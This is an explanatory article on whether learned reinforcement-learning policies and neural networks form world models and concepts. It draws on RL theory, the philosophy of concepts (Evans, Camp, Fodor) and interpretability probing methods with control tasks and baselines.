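# Whether learned AI policies represent their environment with concepts

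## Learned policies, world models and what is inside them

A learned policy is a function, now usually a neural network, that turns an agent's observations into actions. Engineers train this function instead of writing it by hand, and the result is a large collection of numbers that plays chess, steers a robot arm or pushes boxes around a puzzle. Machine learning researchers and philosophers of mind both ask whether those numbers amount to concepts of things in the environment, such as a wall, an opponent's piece or a place the agent has been before. Researchers can investigate this question experimentally because they can record and change anything that happens inside a network.

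A related question concerns world models, which are representations of an environment's state or of how that state changes. Designers build world models into some agents, but other agents may have developed something similar during training without being designed to.

### Policies and values

Most of the agents discussed here are trained by reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which an agent acts, receives a numerical reward and gradually changes to collect more of it. Nobody tells the agent which action was right. At each step it gets an observation, such as a camera image, and picks an action. The environment then changes and returns a new observation and reward. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) defines the policy as a mapping from states to actions, written π(u | x), which gives the probability that the agent takes action u in state x.

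The reward measures only how things went just now. A value function estimates how they will go from here on. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes the return from time t as

G_t = r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + …

where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes late rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps is worth 0.86 now, and after 17 steps 0.84. The value V(s) of a state is the return an agent can expect from that state if it follows a given policy. A close relative, Q(s, a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. An agent with accurate Q-values for the best policy can act simply by taking the action with the highest one.

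One standard way to learn values is to correct each estimate after every step:

V(s) ← V(s) + η [r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

After moving from s to s′ and receiving reward r, the agent shifts its old estimate towards r plus the estimate for s′, with η setting the size of the shift. The rule has terms for states, rewards and one observed successor, but none for walls, objects or what would have happened after another action. If concepts of the environment appear in a policy trained this way, they do so because they helped make the estimates accurate.

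In a small problem, the values can sit in a table with one row per state. The number of rows grows quickly, though. A room with 100 floor tiles, each clean or dirty, has 2¹⁰⁰ possible patterns of dirt, more than 10³⁰. In *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Echchahed and Castro (2025) give large or continuous state spaces as the reason for replacing the table with a deep neural network. Such a network has far fewer adjustable numbers than the table would have rows, so it must use the same numbers to handle many states. A large part of studying the network's concepts is finding out which states it groups together and on what basis.

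### Agents with and without a model

A model-based agent has a predictor of its environment that takes a state and an action and outputs the next state and usually the reward. The designers of a model-free agent neither supply such a predictor nor train one separately. In a maze with two forks in a row and a prize of a different size at each of the four ends, trained agents of both kinds go to the biggest prize, but they choose their routes differently. The model-free agent stores a number for each turn at each fork and takes the turn with the higher number. The model-based agent stores where each turn leads and what lies at each end, then compares the four routes.

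Researchers usually add a model so that the agent can learn from less experience. Murphy notes that on Atari video games, a standard test bed, strong model-free methods need millions of frames, equivalent to many days of play, to reach a level that people reach in minutes. With a model, the agent can practise on predicted experience or look ahead before it moves.

AlphaZero, which learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, looks ahead using Monte Carlo tree search. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) describes the system as a deep network combined with a search. For any position, the network returns a policy (a probability P for each move) and a value (the expected result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win). The search uses the network repeatedly as it builds a tree of possible continuations. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement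 Learning Algorithm* (2017) describes each search as a series of simulated games that run from the root of the tree to a leaf. At each position s along the way, a typical version of the search follows the move a with the highest score Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a)), where Q is the move's average result so far, N counts visits and c is a constant. This formula favours moves that have done well so far, as well as moves with a high P and few visits. When the search reaches a new position, it adds the position to the tree, evaluates it with the network and averages that value into the Q of every move along the path. After many simulations, AlphaZero chooses which move to play based on how often the search visited each candidate. Older versions of Monte Carlo tree search evaluate a new position by playing a partly random game to its end instead of using a network.

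AlphaZero searches using the rules of the game, which its designers supply. The positions in its search tree are therefore real chess positions that anyone can inspect, and the question about concepts concerns the network that evaluates them. Its successor, MuZero, learns its own model and searches with that. Other agents use a learned model mainly for training. DreamerV3, for instance, improves its policy on experience simulated by its learned model and does not search when choosing actions, although the policy takes the model's internal state as input.

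| Agent | Predictor of the environment | Use of the predictor when choosing a move |
|---|---|---|
| Model-free agent | None supplied or separately trained | None |
| AlphaZero | The rules of the game | Tree search |
| MuZero | Learned | Tree search |
| DreamerV3 | Learned | Supplies the policy's input, with no search |

In this engineering sense, a world model is a component. *World Models* (2026), a survey, traces it to an early design by Jürgen Schmidhuber, in which a controller had an extra module that learned to predict future inputs from past inputs and actions. The survey adds that such a model needs to reproduce only the aspects of the world that suffice for prediction and control. MuZero goes far in this direction, since its model is trained to predict rewards, values and the moves that the search prefers, but not the next board or screen. So calling a component a world model does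 not settle whether it represents the board.

Researchers also use "world model" more loosely, for something they infer inside a network that nobody designed to have one. *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) says that the term lacks a precise definition and that the empirical findings have been mixed. Some of the disagreement probably comes from researchers testing different things under the same name.

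### What a network holds while it runs

A neural network consists of many simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function to produce a number called its activation. The units are arranged in layers, and the activations of one layer are the inputs of the next. The first layer receives the raw observation, and the last produces the choice of action. Training sets the weights, which then normally stay fixed, while the activations change with every input. An agent's internal state consists of all its activations while it processes an input, together with any memory it carries from one step to the next.

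An agent often needs memory because a single observation doesn't tell it enough to choose an action. In Murphy's example, an image of a door could come from many places in a building, each of which calls for a different action. A simple remedy is to feed the network the last few observations at once, but then it can't use anything older. In a recurrent network, some of the activations, called the hidden state, return as inputs at the next step. Murphy writes the general scheme as z_{t+1} = SU(z_t, a_t, o_{t+1}), where a state-update function SU combines the old internal state z, the last action a and the new observation o. If an agent of this kind represents a room it has left, the hidden state is the natural place to look for that representation.

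A transformer, the kind of network behind large language models, takes in a sequence of items, such as words, moves in a game or patches of an image, and keeps a list of numbers (a vector) for each. In every layer, an operation called attention computes how relevant the other items are to a given one and adds a mixture of their contents, weighted by relevance, to that item's vector. A small network then processes each vector separately. In a transformer that predicts the next item, each position draws only on itself and earlier ones, and the final vector at the last position determines the prediction. Such a network does not have to compress the past into a running summary, because the earlier items remain available up to some maximum length. It is therefore more interesting if its activations do contain a summary, such as the current state of a board.

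### Two robots in one room

Suppose two robot vacuum cleaners with the same camera and wheels clean the same living room every night for a month. They clean the same tiles by the same route in the same number of minutes, so the owner can find no difference between them. One, the table robot, uses a very long list that pairs each camera picture with a movement. For example, if the picture shows a sofa leg on the left and a wall ahead, it turns right. The other, the map robot, keeps a floor plan showing its own position and the tiles it has covered, and works out a route to the nearest uncovered tile.

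Somebody could tell the two robots apart by moving the sofa, or by asking for the cleaning to end at the window instead of the charging dock. Watching for a second month would not help if the room stayed the same. Opening the robots up would also work, because they are simple machines and one contains a list while the other contains a drawing. A trained network is harder to inspect because it contains columns of numbers, its activations, which are not labelled as a list or a map. It may even combine the two, with something like a map for the middle of the room and a few reflexes for the corner behind the door.

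Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, define a world model using an example close to this one. The world is the state of a real living room, and the world model is the simplified state of a robot vacuum cleaner on a floor plan. A network takes camera input from the room and drives the robot's motors. Roughly, the network uses the floor plan as a world model if its computation passes through an intermediate stage that corresponds to the plan. This stage must give the same state of the plan as simplifying the room directly, and that state must be enough to determine the robot's motion. The paper adds conditions to exclude a "world model" that follows trivially from the data or the task, since even a camera picture of a sofa contains the sofa's position.

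A definition like this combines several requirements, and small changes to the robots show that a system can meet some without meeting others. One requirement is that the content is encoded, meaning that someone can recover the sofa's position from the internal state. Researchers usually check this with a probe, a simple model that they train to read a property from the activations. This requirement is easy to meet, since the table robot would also meet it if its camera picture counted as internal.

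Content can be accurate and readable without guiding action. This would be true of the floor plan if the designers had added it only as a display for the owner's phone, while the list still controlled the wheels.

Even if the robot's internal map does steer its wheels, the map might not be coherent. Suppose the robot reaches the window by going left around the sofa one night and right around it the next. A coherent map would mark the window in the same place both times. If the internal state marks a different place depending on the route, the robot has only a set of routes that happen to work. The parts of the map might also fail to recombine. If they do recombine, a robot that can handle a lamp by the door and a rug by the window should also handle a lamp by the window, even if it has never encountered one there.

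Another test is whether the robot can revise what it has learned. If someone moves the sofa and the robot bumps into it once, it might change every route through that spot or only the route it was on. A further test is whether the robot can use the same plan when the owner wants the cleaning to end somewhere else. Philosophers disagree about which of these abilities a representation needs to count as a concept, so it helps to test for each one separately.

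### Why success at the task settles none of this

A score depends only on the actions an agent takes in the situations that come up, so it cannot show what the agent encodes or which part of that content the agent uses. Incoherence doesn't lower the score as long as every route the agent takes works out. Testing recombination and revision requires new combinations and changed conditions, which a fixed task may never present.

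Researchers have drawn conclusions about how agents represent their environment from how well they perform. In 2015, Mnih and colleagues introduced the first deep reinforcement learning method able to play many Atari games. They wrote that agents facing such tasks "must derive efficient representations of the environment from high-dimensional sensory inputs". Later agents outscored humans on all the Atari games. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) tested trained agents on simplified versions of the games they had mastered, a kind of change that people handle easily. The agents systematically failed, regardless of which learning algorithm had been used to train them. The paper concludes that they had been "selecting the right actions for the wrong reasons".

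An agent can win at Pong for the wrong reason. Each player moves a paddle to return a ball, and the built-in opponent's paddle always follows the ball. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) found that an agent can therefore learn to place its own paddle by looking at the opponent's, without tracking the ball. This shortcut works against that opponent, so we can't infer from a winning score that an agent is guided by the ball. An agent that uses the shortcut may still have information about the ball, because the ball is on the screen and its position may well be recoverable from the agent's activations.

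Even a complete record of a network's behaviour, which is more detailed than a score, can fail to show what is inside the network. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) gives an example using small networks that take a pixel's coordinates and output its colour. Running such a network over all the pixels produces a picture that records its output for every input it can receive. One network, which came from an open-ended evolutionary search called Picbreeder, draws a skull. The researchers used stochastic gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights step by step to reduce error, to train another network to draw the same skull. Each hidden unit's activations also form a picture, so the researchers could compare the two networks unit by unit.

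The two networks differed drastically in their internal structure. The evolved network came close to having a single, separate function for each regularity of the image. In the conventionally trained network, the information about a single regularity was split into redundant pieces and mixed with information about unrelated ones. When the researchers varied the weights, the evolved network was far better at producing variations that kept the structure of the image. Kumar and colleagues hypothesise that large models have the same problem as the conventionally trained network, but they describe their own domain as a toy one. A network that draws one skull is also not a policy. Still, one such pair is enough to show that two networks, including two policies, can agree on every input and be organised quite differently.

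Kumar and colleagues argue against what they call representational optimism, the belief that better performance brings better representations. One argument for optimism is that a list of reflexes grows with every new situation it has to cover, so at some point a map of the environment ought to be more compact. Murphy also cites a proof that an agent able to learn a policy for any multi-step goal must implicitly be learning a world model. But that condition is far stronger than doing well at one task, and a vacuum cleaner that has only ever cleaned one living room does not meet it.

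## What it takes to have a concept

The word "concept" has a weak sense in machine learning and several stronger ones in philosophy, so two people can agree on everything a network does and still disagree about whether it has concepts. Laurence and Margolis (2012), in *The Scope of the Conceptual*, report that philosophers do not agree on where to draw the line between conceptual and nonconceptual states, or even on what should decide it. The paper does report agreement on the clearest cases, which are the parts of ordinary conscious beliefs. When a driver thinks that the left front tyre needs air, LEFT, FRONT and TYRE are concepts (philosophers write the names of concepts in capitals). The competing standards differ in how closely, and in which respects, another state must resemble these parts to count as conceptual.

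### Labels that sort inputs

Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside trained networks, usually use "concept" to mean a labelled property that sorts inputs, or parts of them, into classes. For example, "the king is in check" sorts chess positions into two classes. Researchers credit a network with a concept if they can recover the label from its internal state. In *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, Lovering and Pavlick (2022) state this rule for a set of image networks, saying that a network's output "has" a concept if a linear classifier can learn from it to tell the instances apart. They also add harder tests based on Fodor's theory of concepts.

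By the feature standard, even a raw image of the game has the concept "ball on the left", before any network has processed it. For example, a black screen might show one white ball made of four pixels. A linear probe can calculate the ball's horizontal position by multiplying each pixel's brightness (0 for black, 1 for white) by its column number, counted from the left, then adding up the results and dividing by four. If two of the ball's pixels are in column 30 and two are in column 31, the answer is (30 + 30 + 31 + 31) / 4 = 30.5. Comparing that number with the middle column sorts screens into "ball on the left" and "ball on the right".

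The researcher also chooses the label, and a label can sort screens into two classes even if no player thinks in those terms. One example is "the ball is on the left or the score is even."

The classes a system forms by its own sorting need not be concepts in a stronger sense. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of English speakers, who hear a sharp difference between the sounds /r/ and /l/ without needing a representation of /r/ that they could use in deliberate thinking. The encyclopedia defines concepts as recombinable elements of deliberate conscious thoughts. Taken literally, that would exclude any network that isn't conscious, but the entry allows that the same representations may also occur in perception and non-conscious processing. For the purpose of studying networks, a concept in the stronger sense is a representation that can recombine with others and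 that the system can use independently of the stimulus that prompts it.

### The generality constraint

The British philosopher Gareth Evans proposed the first requirement in 1982. As Carruthers states it in *On being Simple Minded*, Evans's generality constraint requires that anyone who can think that a is F and that b is G must also be able to think that a is G and that b is F. For example, someone who can think that the kettle is hot and that the window is open must also be able to think that the window is hot, even if they never do.

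Evans pictured a thought as the place where two series of thoughts cross, as Clapp and Duhau explain in *Varieties of the generality constraint*. The thought that the kettle is hot belongs both to the series of all thoughts about the kettle and to the series of all thoughts about something being hot. This gives a reason to say that thoughts have parts. If an agent reacted to hot kettles but could do nothing else with kettles or heat, we could just as well describe its reaction as a single unstructured response. Reusable parts also reduce how much an agent has to learn. With 5 objects and 8 properties, an agent can form 40 thoughts from 13 concepts, but without such parts it would have to acquire all 40 separately.

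Evans limited the generality constraint to predicates that suit their subject, so a person who can think that two is prime need not be able to think that Caesar is prime. He also conceded that human thought may meet the constraint only approximately. Clapp and Duhau treat the constraint as a template with three blanks: what counts as being able to have a thought, what counts as having one, and which substitutions a thinker must manage. Depending on how strictly we fill the blanks, the standard ranges from one that ordinary people may well fail to one that is nearly trivial. We therefore learn little from the claim that a network fails the constraint unless we also know whether it had to handle the new combination without further training, and whether a suitable activation pattern was enough or the network also had to act on it.

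Carruthers attributes simple beliefs and desires to honeybees. A bee that has learned that nectar lies 200 metres north of the hive can use this information to fly north when it wants nectar, and to fly south when it is at the nectar and wants to go home. A critic could object that a bee scouting for a new nest probably represents only where each cavity lies relative to the hive, never where one cavity lies relative to another. Carruthers answers that never having a thought is different from being unable to have it. Most people have never considered whether mountains are harder to eat than rocks, though they could. If bees have no mental map from which they could work out where the cavities lie relative to each other, he attributes this to their limited powers of inference rather than to a lack of structure in their beliefs.

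That answer lets bees count as having concepts, but it also makes the constraint hard to fail, because any missing combination might be one the animal has no use for. Carruthers's better evidence is that the bee combines one piece of information with two different goals.

### Thinking about what is not there

Elisabeth Camp argued in 2009 that a creature falls short of conceptual thought if it combines its representations only in response to whatever is in front of it, even if it can combine them in every permitted way. Quilty-Dunn (2020), in *Concepts and predication from perception to cognition*, quotes her requirement that concepts be recombinable "in an actively self-generated, stimulus-independent way". Creatures that fail this requirement are, in her words, "passive reactors, at the mercy of their environments". Camp wants a theory of concepts to explain the work we expect concepts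 to do, including active and rational thinking.

Tyler Burge reaches a similar conclusion from the structure of sentences. In "that table is brown", the speaker uses "table" to help pick out an object and "brown" to say something about it. Burge holds that a concept must be able to serve the second purpose, and that perception only ever serves the first.

Independence from the stimulus comes in degrees. Camp contrasts spontaneous recombination with a "causal-counterfactual" kind that happens only when suitable stimuli are present. In *Conceptual recombination and stimulus-independence in non-human animals*, Danón (2022) divides each kind in two. The table applies the four grades to an animal that can think of a wolf at the river.

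| Grade | When the animal can have the thought |
|---|---|
| Narrow causal-counterfactual | Only while it perceives the wolf there |
| Broad causal-counterfactual | Also when something present indicates a wolf, such as fresh tracks |
| Lean spontaneous | Without any present cue, provided it has learned this from experience or represents it innately |
| Robust spontaneous | Without a cue, and without having met the situation before |

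An animal at the third grade can keep a model of places it cannot currently see, but it cannot imagine a situation that is new to it.

### Fodor's five conditions

Jerry Fodor, an American philosopher who held that thinking is computation over mental symbols, set out five conditions in 1998. Lovering and Pavlick quote them, and Stainton and Viger (2000) summarise them in a review of Fodor's book. The reasons for the conditions are quite different.

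1. Concepts are particular things in the mind that act as causes and effects. Fodor wants a thought about rain to be part of what makes someone pick up an umbrella.
2. Things in the world fall under concepts. CAT applies to cats, which means that a thinker can also apply it wrongly, for example to a skunk in poor light.
3. Concepts are constituents of thoughts, and often of other concepts, and a thought inherits its content from its constituents. This is meant to explain why anyone who can think that Mary loves John can also think that John loves Mary.
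4. People learn quite a lot of their concepts. This was awkward for Fodor, who had argued in the 1970s that learning a concept means framing and testing hypotheses, so that a learner needs an inner language to frame them in. In the 1998 book, acquiring a concept is instead a matter of becoming "locked" by a law of nature to the property that the concept expresses.
5. Concepts are public, in that two people can have the same one. Otherwise a generalisation such as "people who think it is raining take umbrellas" could not cover more than one person.

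The third condition overlaps with the generality constraint. Clapp and Duhau point out that Evans treats the shared idea as a requirement on any theory of thought, while Fodor treats it as a fact about minds that needs an explanation. Fodor also used that fact to argue against neural networks as models of the mind.

On one reading, the first condition overlaps with Camp's requirement. Lovering and Pavlick take "mental" to imply that a representation can occur without its usual stimulus. For example, a person who thinks "if it were raining" uses the concept RAIN when it is dry.

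### Representing without concepts

A state might fail all of these standards and still represent something. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nonconceptual Mental Content* (2003), the central idea of nonconceptual content is that a mental state can represent the world even if its bearer lacks the concepts needed to specify what it represents.

Many philosophers accept that a description of a belief should use only concepts that the believer has. If someone believes that their car is in the driveway, a physicist could describe the same state of affairs in terms of particles, but this would misreport the belief, because the owner doesn't think of the car that way. Defenders of nonconceptual content drop this rule for some other states, mainly perceptual experience, early stages of visual processing, and the states of animals and infants that seem to lack concepts.

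One argument that perception is free of concepts is that people can tell millions of shades apart, but English has only about eleven basic colour terms, and even with compounds such as "lime green" its vocabulary falls far short. Another is that a dog looking at a mobile phone may see much the same thing as a person, though it surely lacks the concept MOBILE PHONE. Laurence and Margolis reply that neither argument succeeds. The dog's perception could consist of simpler concepts, such as SILVER, SHINY and RECTANGULAR. A perception that a thinker brings under a new concept may already have involved other concepts.

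This reply also applies to networks. An agent that lacks our concept BALL might have a different concept that no human label matches, so a failed search for BALL does not show that the agent has no concepts.

Philosophers have also disputed whether a creature can have nonconceptual content without having any concepts. Christopher Peacocke, who developed an early account of such content, first argued that it cannot. José Luis Bermúdez disagreed, since he wanted to use nonconceptual content to explain the behaviour of animals without language, and Peacocke later changed his mind. If Peacocke's first view were right, a network would need some concepts before any of its states could represent anything.

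### The digger wasp and her tower

The Australian digger wasp is a useful test of these standards. Carruthers, relying on work by the biologists Gould and Gould, writes that the female builds a tower with a bell at the top over the burrow where she lays her eggs. This keeps out a smaller species of wasp that would lay its own eggs there. She starts the bell when the tower is three times as long as her body.

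A female digger wasp measures length with her body, so perhaps she has the concept THREE BODY LENGTHS. Carruthers (2009), in *Invertebrate concepts confront the generality constraint (and win)*, uses her as an example of behavior that looks like concept use but does not qualify, because concepts are the building blocks of thought.

Experiments support this verdict. If someone gradually buries the tower while she is working on it, she keeps adding to it, so she does respond to its length. If someone buries the tower after she has started the bell, she doesn't notice, and the bell ends up half on the ground, where it is useless. If someone drills a small hole in the neck of the tower, she builds a second tower and bell on top of the hole. Carruthers explains this behavior with a series of innate routines, each guided by perception and ended by a simple stopping rule. The length measurement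 stops one routine, and nothing in the experiments suggests that she can use it for anything else.

She easily passes the feature standard. Her behaviour sorts towers into too short and long enough, and a researcher could presumably read the difference from her nervous system. Her measurement also seems to meet Fodor's first condition, since it makes her start on the bell. Evans's constraint is harder to meet, because she would have to be able to apply the same length to something else, such as the burrow, or a different length to the finished tower. She is even further from meeting Camp's requirement, because she takes the measurement only while building. Her state may still have nonconceptual content, representing the tower as long enough even though she has no concept of length. *Invertebrate Minds* likewise describes perception-like states as guiding behaviour in organisms that may be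 incapable of conceptual thought.

Carruthers's defence of the bees does not seem to work for the wasp. It would require that she has no interest in other lengths, but when her bell is lying in the sand, she has every reason to notice that her tower is now too short.

The verdict covers one measurement in one building routine and should not be extended to wasps in general. According to Mongabay's *A Mother's Day lesson from a digger wasp* (2026), females of another species, *Ammophila pubescens*, can remember the locations of as many as nine active nests at once and return to feed the larvae, which are at different stages of growth. Stories of insect rigidity can also go beyond the evidence. In a famous example that Carruthers repeats, a Sphex wasp inspects her burrow again each time an experimenter moves her cricket away from the entrance, and the sequence can go on indefinitely. Keijzer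 (2013), in *The Sphex story*, traces the observation to 1879 and calls the anecdote questionable because the actual results contrast with its clear message.

### A network that tracks a ball

Suppose a network plays Pong using an internal signal that tracks the ball, unlike an agent that relied on its opponent's paddle. A probe can read the ball's position from that signal, so the network has a concept of the ball in the sense of an internal feature that represents it.

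The generality constraint concerns how the signal is organised. If the network uses one set of activations for a high ball and an unrelated set for a high paddle, it has no general concept HIGH that it could apply to both. Researchers could look for reusable parts by leaving a combination out of training, such as a fast ball in the top corner, and then checking whether the network handles it.

Stimulus-independence depends partly on the network's design. If a network has no memory and sees only the last four frames, those frames fix all its activations, so it stays within Danón's first two grades however well it plays. A recurrent network could track the ball while it is hidden, but earlier frames would still have prompted the memory. DreamerV3 comes closer, because it generates simulated experience without a game screen prompting each state. Camp would presumably still ask whether the agent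 itself starts and directs the simulation.

The signal meets some of Fodor's conditions for a concept but may not meet others. It causes the paddle to move, and the network acquired it by learning. It is less clear what the signal applies to. If it responds to every small bright square, then it applies to all small bright squares, not only to balls. It is also unclear whether two separately trained networks share a concept just because a researcher can use the label "ball" for both.

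The network may fail the stricter standards and still represent where the ball is. When we say that it represents the ball as two-thirds of the way up the screen, we are using the concepts BALL and TWO-THIRDS, but the network need not have them.

### Whether concepts require abilities

Evans and Camp explain concepts in terms of what a thinker can do. Fodor, in *Having Concepts*, holds that someone has the concept C if they can think about Cs "as such". He rejects the common view that having it means being able to tell Cs from other things, or to recognise certain inferences about Cs as valid. Quilty-Dunn goes further and denies that having a concept requires any cognitive ability, including the ability to use the concept when the relevant stimulus is absent.

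We might explain a person's ability to draw inferences by saying that their mind operates on certain representations. Quilty-Dunn argues that this explanation becomes circular if we define those representations by that same ability.

Another argument starts from an imagined thinker with very little working memory, who has the complex concept HORSE THAT IS SMALLER THAN THE LARGEST CLYDESDALE ON EARTH but runs out of memory whenever they try to build it into a longer thought. They cannot recombine the concept, yet they seem to have it. A whole species might be like this without anything having gone wrong. If a memory chip would let its members recombine a concept freely, they plausibly had the concept before they got the chip. Quilty-Dunn concludes that to have a concept is to have a certain symbol stored in memory, even if its owner can't retrieve it. McGinn uses the simpler comparison of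 a paralysed person, who has legs but cannot walk, to argue in *Fodor on Concept Possession* that Fodor's own definition relies too much on ability.

Quilty-Dunn denies that having a concept consists in having certain abilities, but accepts that abilities are evidence of concepts, and sometimes excellent evidence. This responds to the worry that a concept stored without any ability would be impossible to detect, so that no experiment could count against its presence. Quilty-Dunn also describes a structure to look for. When people or animals follow an object with their eyes, their perceptual representations pick out the individual, keep track of it and attribute features and categories to it. On this view, we would have evidence that the Pong network has concepts if one part of its state represented an individual object and another part represented what that object is like. Danón keeps the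 link between concepts and abilities, but proposes as a compromise that an animal that can respond only to present stimuli can have concepts in a weak sense.

Both sides can treat a successful test as evidence of a concept, but they differ over what a failure shows. If the Pong network cannot use its ball signal in a new task, someone who takes concepts to be abilities will count this against its having a concept of the ball, while Quilty-Dunn could blame the processing around the signal. Researchers can try something like the memory chip on a network by freezing its weights and attaching a memory or a new output. But the added part usually needs its own training, which might supply the concept the researchers are looking for.

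### Several kinds of concept

Some philosophers doubt that there is a single standard for having a concept. Martínez-Manrique argues in *Systematicity and Conceptual Pluralism* that there are different kinds of concept, which all belong to central cognition and justify us in attributing beliefs, but may otherwise differ. Drawing on research into the differences between animal and human thought, Martínez-Manrique suggests that two processing systems work on two kinds of concept, and that only one kind recombines as freely as Fodor requires. On this view, Evans's constraint is a condition on when we may attribute beliefs, and minds with different designs could meet it in different ways.

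Pluralism requires every kind of concept to have the two shared properties, so it isn't so permissive that every internal state counts. The digger wasp's measurement is not a concept even under pluralism, because it serves a single routine and, on Carruthers's account, does not contribute to any belief.

A concept is also distinct from what its owner knows about the things it applies to. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science calls this knowledge a *conception*. An agent could have a concept of a ball and know very little about balls. Psychologists once looked for a single form that conceptions take, such as a definition, a typical example or a small theory, and found that people use several, depending on the occasion.

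Different experiments therefore bear on different standards. A probe tests for a feature concept. An intervention, in which researchers change the agent's internal state and watch what it does, tests Fodor's condition that concepts act as causes. Coherence tests check whether an agent treats the same thing as the same on different occasions. Evans and Fodor both assume this, since a part that changes with every use is not reusable. New combinations of familiar elements directly test the generality constraint and Fodor's third condition. Camp's requirement is relevant when an agent has to plan for a goal it has not reached, or change its plans because of something it can no longer see.

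An agent that fails the last and strictest of these tests may still represent its environment. The digger wasp, for example, fails it, but her measurements still keep the bell off the ground as long as nobody interferes.

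## Encoded information and the tests for it

Researchers usually test whether an agent's internal state encodes a property of the environment (a feature concept) by training a probe to predict the property from that state. Probes take little compute, but one can score highly because it computes the property itself or because the agent's input already shows the property.

### How a linear probe works

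In the Atari game Breakout, the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball into rows of bricks. To find out whether a network encodes the ball's horizontal position, a researcher runs it on, say, 10,000 frames without changing its weights. For each frame, the researcher saves the activations of one layer, h₁ to h_d, and looks up the ball's true position y in the console's memory. The probe predicts the position as a weighted sum:

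ŷ = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d + b

The researcher chooses the weights w and the constant b to make the squared errors as small as possible on most of the frames, usually with a penalty on large weights. The remaining frames serve as the test:

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

Here ȳ is the ball's average position. A perfect probe gets an R² of 1, and one that always guesses the average gets 0. A probe does worse than that, with a negative R², when it has learned accidental patterns that don't carry over to new frames. If the property is a class, such as "the king is in check", the probe computes a weighted sum for each class and picks the class with the largest sum. The researcher then reports the probe's accuracy.

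A network might also encode a property in a form that no weighted sum can recover, so some researchers use a small neural network as the probe. This makes it harder to tell whether the original network encoded the property or the probe computed it from other information.

### When the probe does the work

If the activations preserve everything in the original image, a large enough probe could itself learn to find the ball, just as it could from the image. More generally, Hewitt and Liang (2019) argue in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if no information has been lost, an expressive enough probe with enough training data can learn any task.

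Their remedy is to train the same kind of probe on a second task that it can only memorise. They tested whether probes could read a word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, a language network. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same in every sentence, so "cat" might always count as a verb. Nothing about language predicts these tags, so a probe can get them right only by recognising each word and remembering its tag. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

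| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Small network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are equally accurate on the real task, but the one with 1,000 hidden units is almost as accurate at learning random labels. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but they were more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that accuracy may be slightly higher on the first layer because words are easier to identify there.

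*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts the need for controls but objects to this one. The best possible model for the control task only memorises, and the task is unlike real language, where "love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence. Selectivity therefore measures how well a probe memorises, which is only one of the ways a probe could compute a property itself instead of reading it from the network.

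Game-playing agents have no vocabulary, so the experimenter has to decide what a probe might memorise instead of words. In a maze, a suitable control would give each cell a fixed random label. A probe for "there is a wall to the left" that does equally well on the random labels may just be recognising cells. A probe could also rely on position in time. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) had this problem with language models, because the outcome its probes predicted was more common for states early in a chain of reasoning. One of its controls shuffled the real labels among states at the same position, so a probe that used only position would do no better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control. A probe for the score in Breakout would need a similar control, because scores rise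 as the game goes on.

### When the input already shows it

Selectivity doesn't address the other weakness of probes, that the property may be easy to read from the input before the network does anything. For example, a weighted sum of the pixels gives the exact position of the white ball on a black screen. Selectivity compares two tasks on the same activations, so it can't show whether a probe on the pixels would have done just as well. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, takes high selectivity to indicate that a representation genuinely encodes the property. That is correct, but the raw image is also a representation, so high selectivity doesn't show that the network made the property any easier to read.

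Researchers therefore compare the result with several baselines:

- **Raw input.** If a probe does equally well on the pixels, the network has not made the property any easier to read.
- **An untrained network.** A copy with random weights shows how much comes from the network's design alone.
- **Shuffled labels.** Pairing each frame with another frame's label shows what score to expect when there is nothing to find.

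These baselines can disagree, and the raw input is often the most informative.

### A definition of a world model

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg build similar precautions into their definition of a world model. With their robot vacuum cleaner, the definition looks like this:

```
camera image X ---f1---> activations Z ---f2---> motor commands Y
      ^                       |
      | α                     | g
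      |                       v
real room W ------φ-----> floor plan M
```

The camera, α, turns the room into an image. The network's early layers, f1, turn the image into activations, and its later layers, f2, turn those into motor commands. The function g is a probe that reads a floor plan from the activations, while φ is the simplification that a person would make by looking at the room and drawing the plan. The activations contain the world model M if both routes from the room to the plan give the same result:

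φ(W) = g(f1(α(W)))

Real networks rarely satisfy an equation exactly, so a good approximation is enough.

The functions g and φ must also be simple, in a sense fixed beforehand. Otherwise every network would count as containing a world model, because someone could choose any g, call its output the "floor plan", and define φ as whatever makes the equation true. For g, "simple" often means linear. It is harder to say what it means for φ, because nobody can describe a living room mathematically. The paper suggests using functions that a person can describe or quickly compute, and describes this criterion as somewhat vague.

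Three further conditions deal with cases that would satisfy the equation without being interesting.

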